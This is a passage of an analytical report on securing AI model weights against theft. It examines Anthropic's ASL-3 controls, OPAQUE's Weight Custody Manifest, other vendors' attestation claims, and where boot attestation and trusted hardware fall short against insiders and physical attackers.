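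The policy's category of "most attackers" includes hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state programmes that attack widely. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, as well as roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unreported flaws.

The claim covers employees who have no access to the systems that process weights, but not those who have such access or can request it. It therefore covers a criminal who hijacks an engineer's account, but may not cover the same engineer stealing the weights on their own initiative.

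Excluding about ten highly capable groups made sense if few others could find and exploit unknown flaws. In 2026, an AI system from XBOW found a Linux kernel flaw, which suggests that this skill may spread. If it does, a criminal gang could approach the capability of the attackers that the policy excludes.

Anthropic reports more than 100 new controls and describes four in some detail:

- *Two-party control*: an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
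- *Outbound bandwidth limits*: Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights.
- *Software control on staff devices*: these devices run only approved programs.
- *Code review*: sensitive code needs signed changes, and some changes need extra reviewers.

Two-party control makes it harder to copy weights through the authorised route, which boot attestation can't detect, because a stolen administrator password is no longer enough. Code review makes an approved hash more meaningful because more people have examined the code behind it.

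Anthropic's report doesn't mention boot attestation by name. It uses the word "attestations" to mean auditors' statements about the company's controls. The report describes only some of Anthropic's measures, so the omission isn't evidence that its servers lack boot attestation. Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to verify integrity, which could involve measured boot, but it doesn't specify the method.

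In May 2025, the bandwidth limits were in place but "preliminary". Anthropic expected them to become low enough "over time" that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. Whether they are low enough depends on the limit and on how long detection takes, and the report gives neither figure. If staff needed ten days to notice a theft, a limit of 60 GB a day would let a thief copy all 600 GB of the example model in that time. In its 2026 announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic wrote that it had been improving the ASL-3 safeguards since activating them, which doesn't show how tight the limits now are.

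Anthropic's wording on confidential computing is more tentative. When introducing its design paper with Pattern Labs, Anthropic wrote that it "can use" confidential inference as "one component" of weight security, which leaves open whether it has done so. In the same announcement, it described data as readable only on servers that "can prove themselves trustworthy". A server can prove which hardware and software it started with, but someone still has to decide whether to trust that hardware and software.

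Outside auditors reviewed an early design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also holds general security certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, and hires penetration testers. The ASL-3 report doesn't include the auditors' or testers' findings, so readers have to rely on the company's summary of them. Anthropic writes that it is not declaring "total assurance", and its list of remaining work includes reducing exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them.

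Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Companies with similar frameworks can still protect their servers differently, so Anthropic's account isn't evidence of how the other two protect theirs.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format for stating when a key service may release the model key. Like NVIDIA's reference design, it is for customers who run a provider's secret model on infrastructure they control. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the release as a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite.

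Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the manifest format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (23 September 2026). Each manifest identifies one set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that the key service should accept. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it.

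Before releasing the model key, the key service checks the certificates, signatures and revocation records behind the evidence, along with its own single-use random number. It also checks that the manifest lists the measurement of the program that will serve the model. If the manifest requires GPU evidence, the service checks that too. When everything matches, it encrypts the key so that only that program can read it, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. An attacker who forwards another machine's genuine evidence therefore doesn't get a readable key.

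The key service also has to know in advance which manifest to trust. Otherwise an attacker could write a manifest that accepts a malicious program, sign it with two keys of their own, and submit it with valid signatures. Siddique's example avoids this by fixing the manifest's identity at the key service before any request arrives.

Siddique ran that example with version 0.28.2 of the software kit. The key service returned a placeholder key for a request with the approved measurement. It refused a second request, which had the measurement of a modified program, because that measurement wasn't on the accepted list. Both requests used artificial evidence, and the run involved no real weights or TEE. The run supports a claim about how the key service decides whether to release a key, but not a claim that any hardware kept a secret.

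Siddique also acknowledges that approved software may be unsafe: "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." The builder therefore has to search the program for ways to export the weights before approving its measurement.

#### After the key arrives

Under WCM, the serving program must renew its authorisation at set intervals after it first receives the key. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. On an ordinary node, withdrawing a key leaves a loaded model running until somebody stops it.

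If an authorisation lasts an hour and the program renews it at 10:00, the program may continue until 11:00 even if the builder withdraws approval at 10:05. Those 55 minutes are enough to copy 600 GB, even at one per cent of the network card's speed. A shorter authorisation period reduces the exposure, but a brief failure of the key service can then shut down every healthy copy of the model.

The deadline works only if the serving program enforces it. An intruder who controls the program can disable the timer or copy the weights before the deadline. The program also needs a reliable clock. If it took the time from the customer's host, an administrator could slow the clock to extend the hour. Siddique leaves it to deployment teams to connect the renewal rule to the serving software and a suitable time source.

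Siddique warns that a change of state in the Python program doesn't establish that the key has been wiped from memory. The program might record the key as deleted while its 64 bytes are still there. Even after the key is completely wiped, the decrypted weights stay in GPU memory until the program unloads the model.

#### What OPAQUE has tested

The public test suite has 91 cases, which Help Net Security splits across four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). The cases cover manifest signatures, key release, behaviour after release and the history of models derived from other models. The processor evidence relies on artificial certificates, and the suite doesn't check the GPU's cryptographic evidence. In the Agentic AI Foundation's article, Siddique calls a passing run a self-test, "not independent certification".

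OPAQUE says it also ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. That would be stronger evidence, but it comes from OPAQUE's own account. The company also reports that two separate builds of the software kit matched across 5,948 files, but matching builds don't rule out a flaw in the code.

Siddique describes the product in broader terms than these tests cover: "WCM protects the model from the customer." The customer, who is the attacker in this claim, may own the server. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE acknowledges that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. In an earlier article for the Agentic AI Foundation about attested records of AI agents' actions, Siddique wrote that such evidence relies on the attacker being remote or a rogue administrator, not someone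 with physical possession of the machine. He cited TEE.fail as the reason.

WCM relies on the same kind of hardware, so it may protect the model from a customer who logs in as administrator. But the claim of protection is much weaker against a customer who opens the case and fits an interposer.

### Available, planned and aimed at something else

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, announced a six-layer security framework. It says its attestation services are available and that a key service can require valid evidence before it releases a secret. But under "Zero In-Use Access", CoreWeave only "intends" to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the links between GPUs. That layer matters most for a large model in use. The example model needs several GPUs, so its weights and intermediate results depend on all of them being protected. CoreWeave expects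 the eight-GPU servers it names for this purpose in the last quarter of 2026.

Chen Goldberg, CoreWeave's head of product and engineering, says in the announcement that security "cannot rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior". Yet "Zero Model Data", another of the six layers, is a promise that CoreWeave doesn't train its own models on customers' data or weights. A boot quote from a customer's node couldn't confirm that CoreWeave keeps this promise, because it contains no record of what CoreWeave does elsewhere.

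The AI developer Cohere uses attestation mainly to protect customers' prompts and the model's answers. Cohere's *Security Model* describes an encrypted service designed to keep both from everyone involved in running it, including Cohere. The stated goal doesn't mention keeping the weights secret, although the same isolation might also hide them from the host. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* lists the service as a beta.

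Tinfoil's *Model weights*, documentation from a confidential computing provider, states that attestation proves what code and configuration "were present when the enclave booted". Servers usually load the weights from disk, so Tinfoil prepares them as a separate package that the system can verify, which lets a user detect substituted weights. A thief's exact copy would pass the same check, as with the authentication tag in MITRE's draft.

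| Statement | Kind of claim | Role of attestation | Status | Public basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 security | Attacker | Not named | In place since May 2025, with preliminary bandwidth limits | Company report that mentions outside audits |
| Anthropic, confidential inference | Mechanism | Shows which servers can read the data | Described as an option | Company announcement and design paper |
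| Agentic AI Foundation, on WCM | Mechanism | Decides whether the key service releases the key | Developer preview | OPAQUE's specification and self-tests |
| CoreWeave, infrastructure checks | Mechanism | Verifies the infrastructure and can control key release | Available | Company announcement |
| CoreWeave, protection in use | Mechanism | Part of the planned confidential computing | Planned | Company announcement |
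| Cohere, prompts and answers | Attacker | Supports the isolation | Beta | Company documentation |
| Tinfoil, code at boot | Mechanism | Proves what was present at boot | Offered to customers | Company documentation |

Outside researchers have studied the hardware used in some of these products more openly. CENSUS tested an Intel and NVIDIA system on Google Cloud, and the TEE.fail team attacked several processors. Their results help a buyer judge what a TEE can do, but they don't show whether a particular company configured its TEE correctly or who there can approve a new measurement.

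### One statement about weights, part by part

Of these vendors, Fortanix, which sells key management and confidential computing, comes closest to claiming that weights cannot leak. In a blog post, it advises companies to attest the environment, release the key directly to the approved program, and decrypt the weights only there. According to the post, readable weights then never exist on the disk or in memory that the host can see.

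The first column of the table divides that result into parts that an auditor could examine.

| Part of the statement | Evidence that would support it | What boot attestation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The key went to the approved environment | A valid quote, a list of approved processors and assurance that nobody has stolen the signing key | The quote |
| The host can't read the environment's memory | Outside tests of the processor and GPU, and failed attempts to dump the memory | Evidence that the protection was on |
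| No readable weights reach the disk | A review of swap, crash dumps, logs and temporary files, and a search of the disk after a trial | The hash of the reviewed settings, if the measurements include them |
| Both protections last as long as the weights are loaded | Monitoring, update records and tests of the running system | A record of the starting state |

An operator can test the statement in the third row with a dummy model that contains a recognisable number, much as the LeftoverLocals researchers filled GPU memory with 123. The operator runs the model, crashes the inference server, and searches every disk for the number. The statement is false for that configuration if the number turns up, but a search that doesn't find it supports the statement only for the events in the trial. For example, an operator who never filled the main memory wouldn't know whether swapping leaks the weights.

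Fortanix also writes that the weights should go into "encrypted memory". On the Hopper system described earlier, the guest's main memory is encrypted, but GPU memory holds the weights in readable form, protected by hardware firewalls. An auditor therefore has to test the firewalls as well as the encryption.

Even if an auditor confirmed every row, a thief could still have the weights. An intruder who exploits the inference server can re-encrypt the weights inside the guest with their own key and send them out through the host. No readable copy reaches the disk or the host's memory, so Fortanix's statement remains true even though the intruder has the weights.
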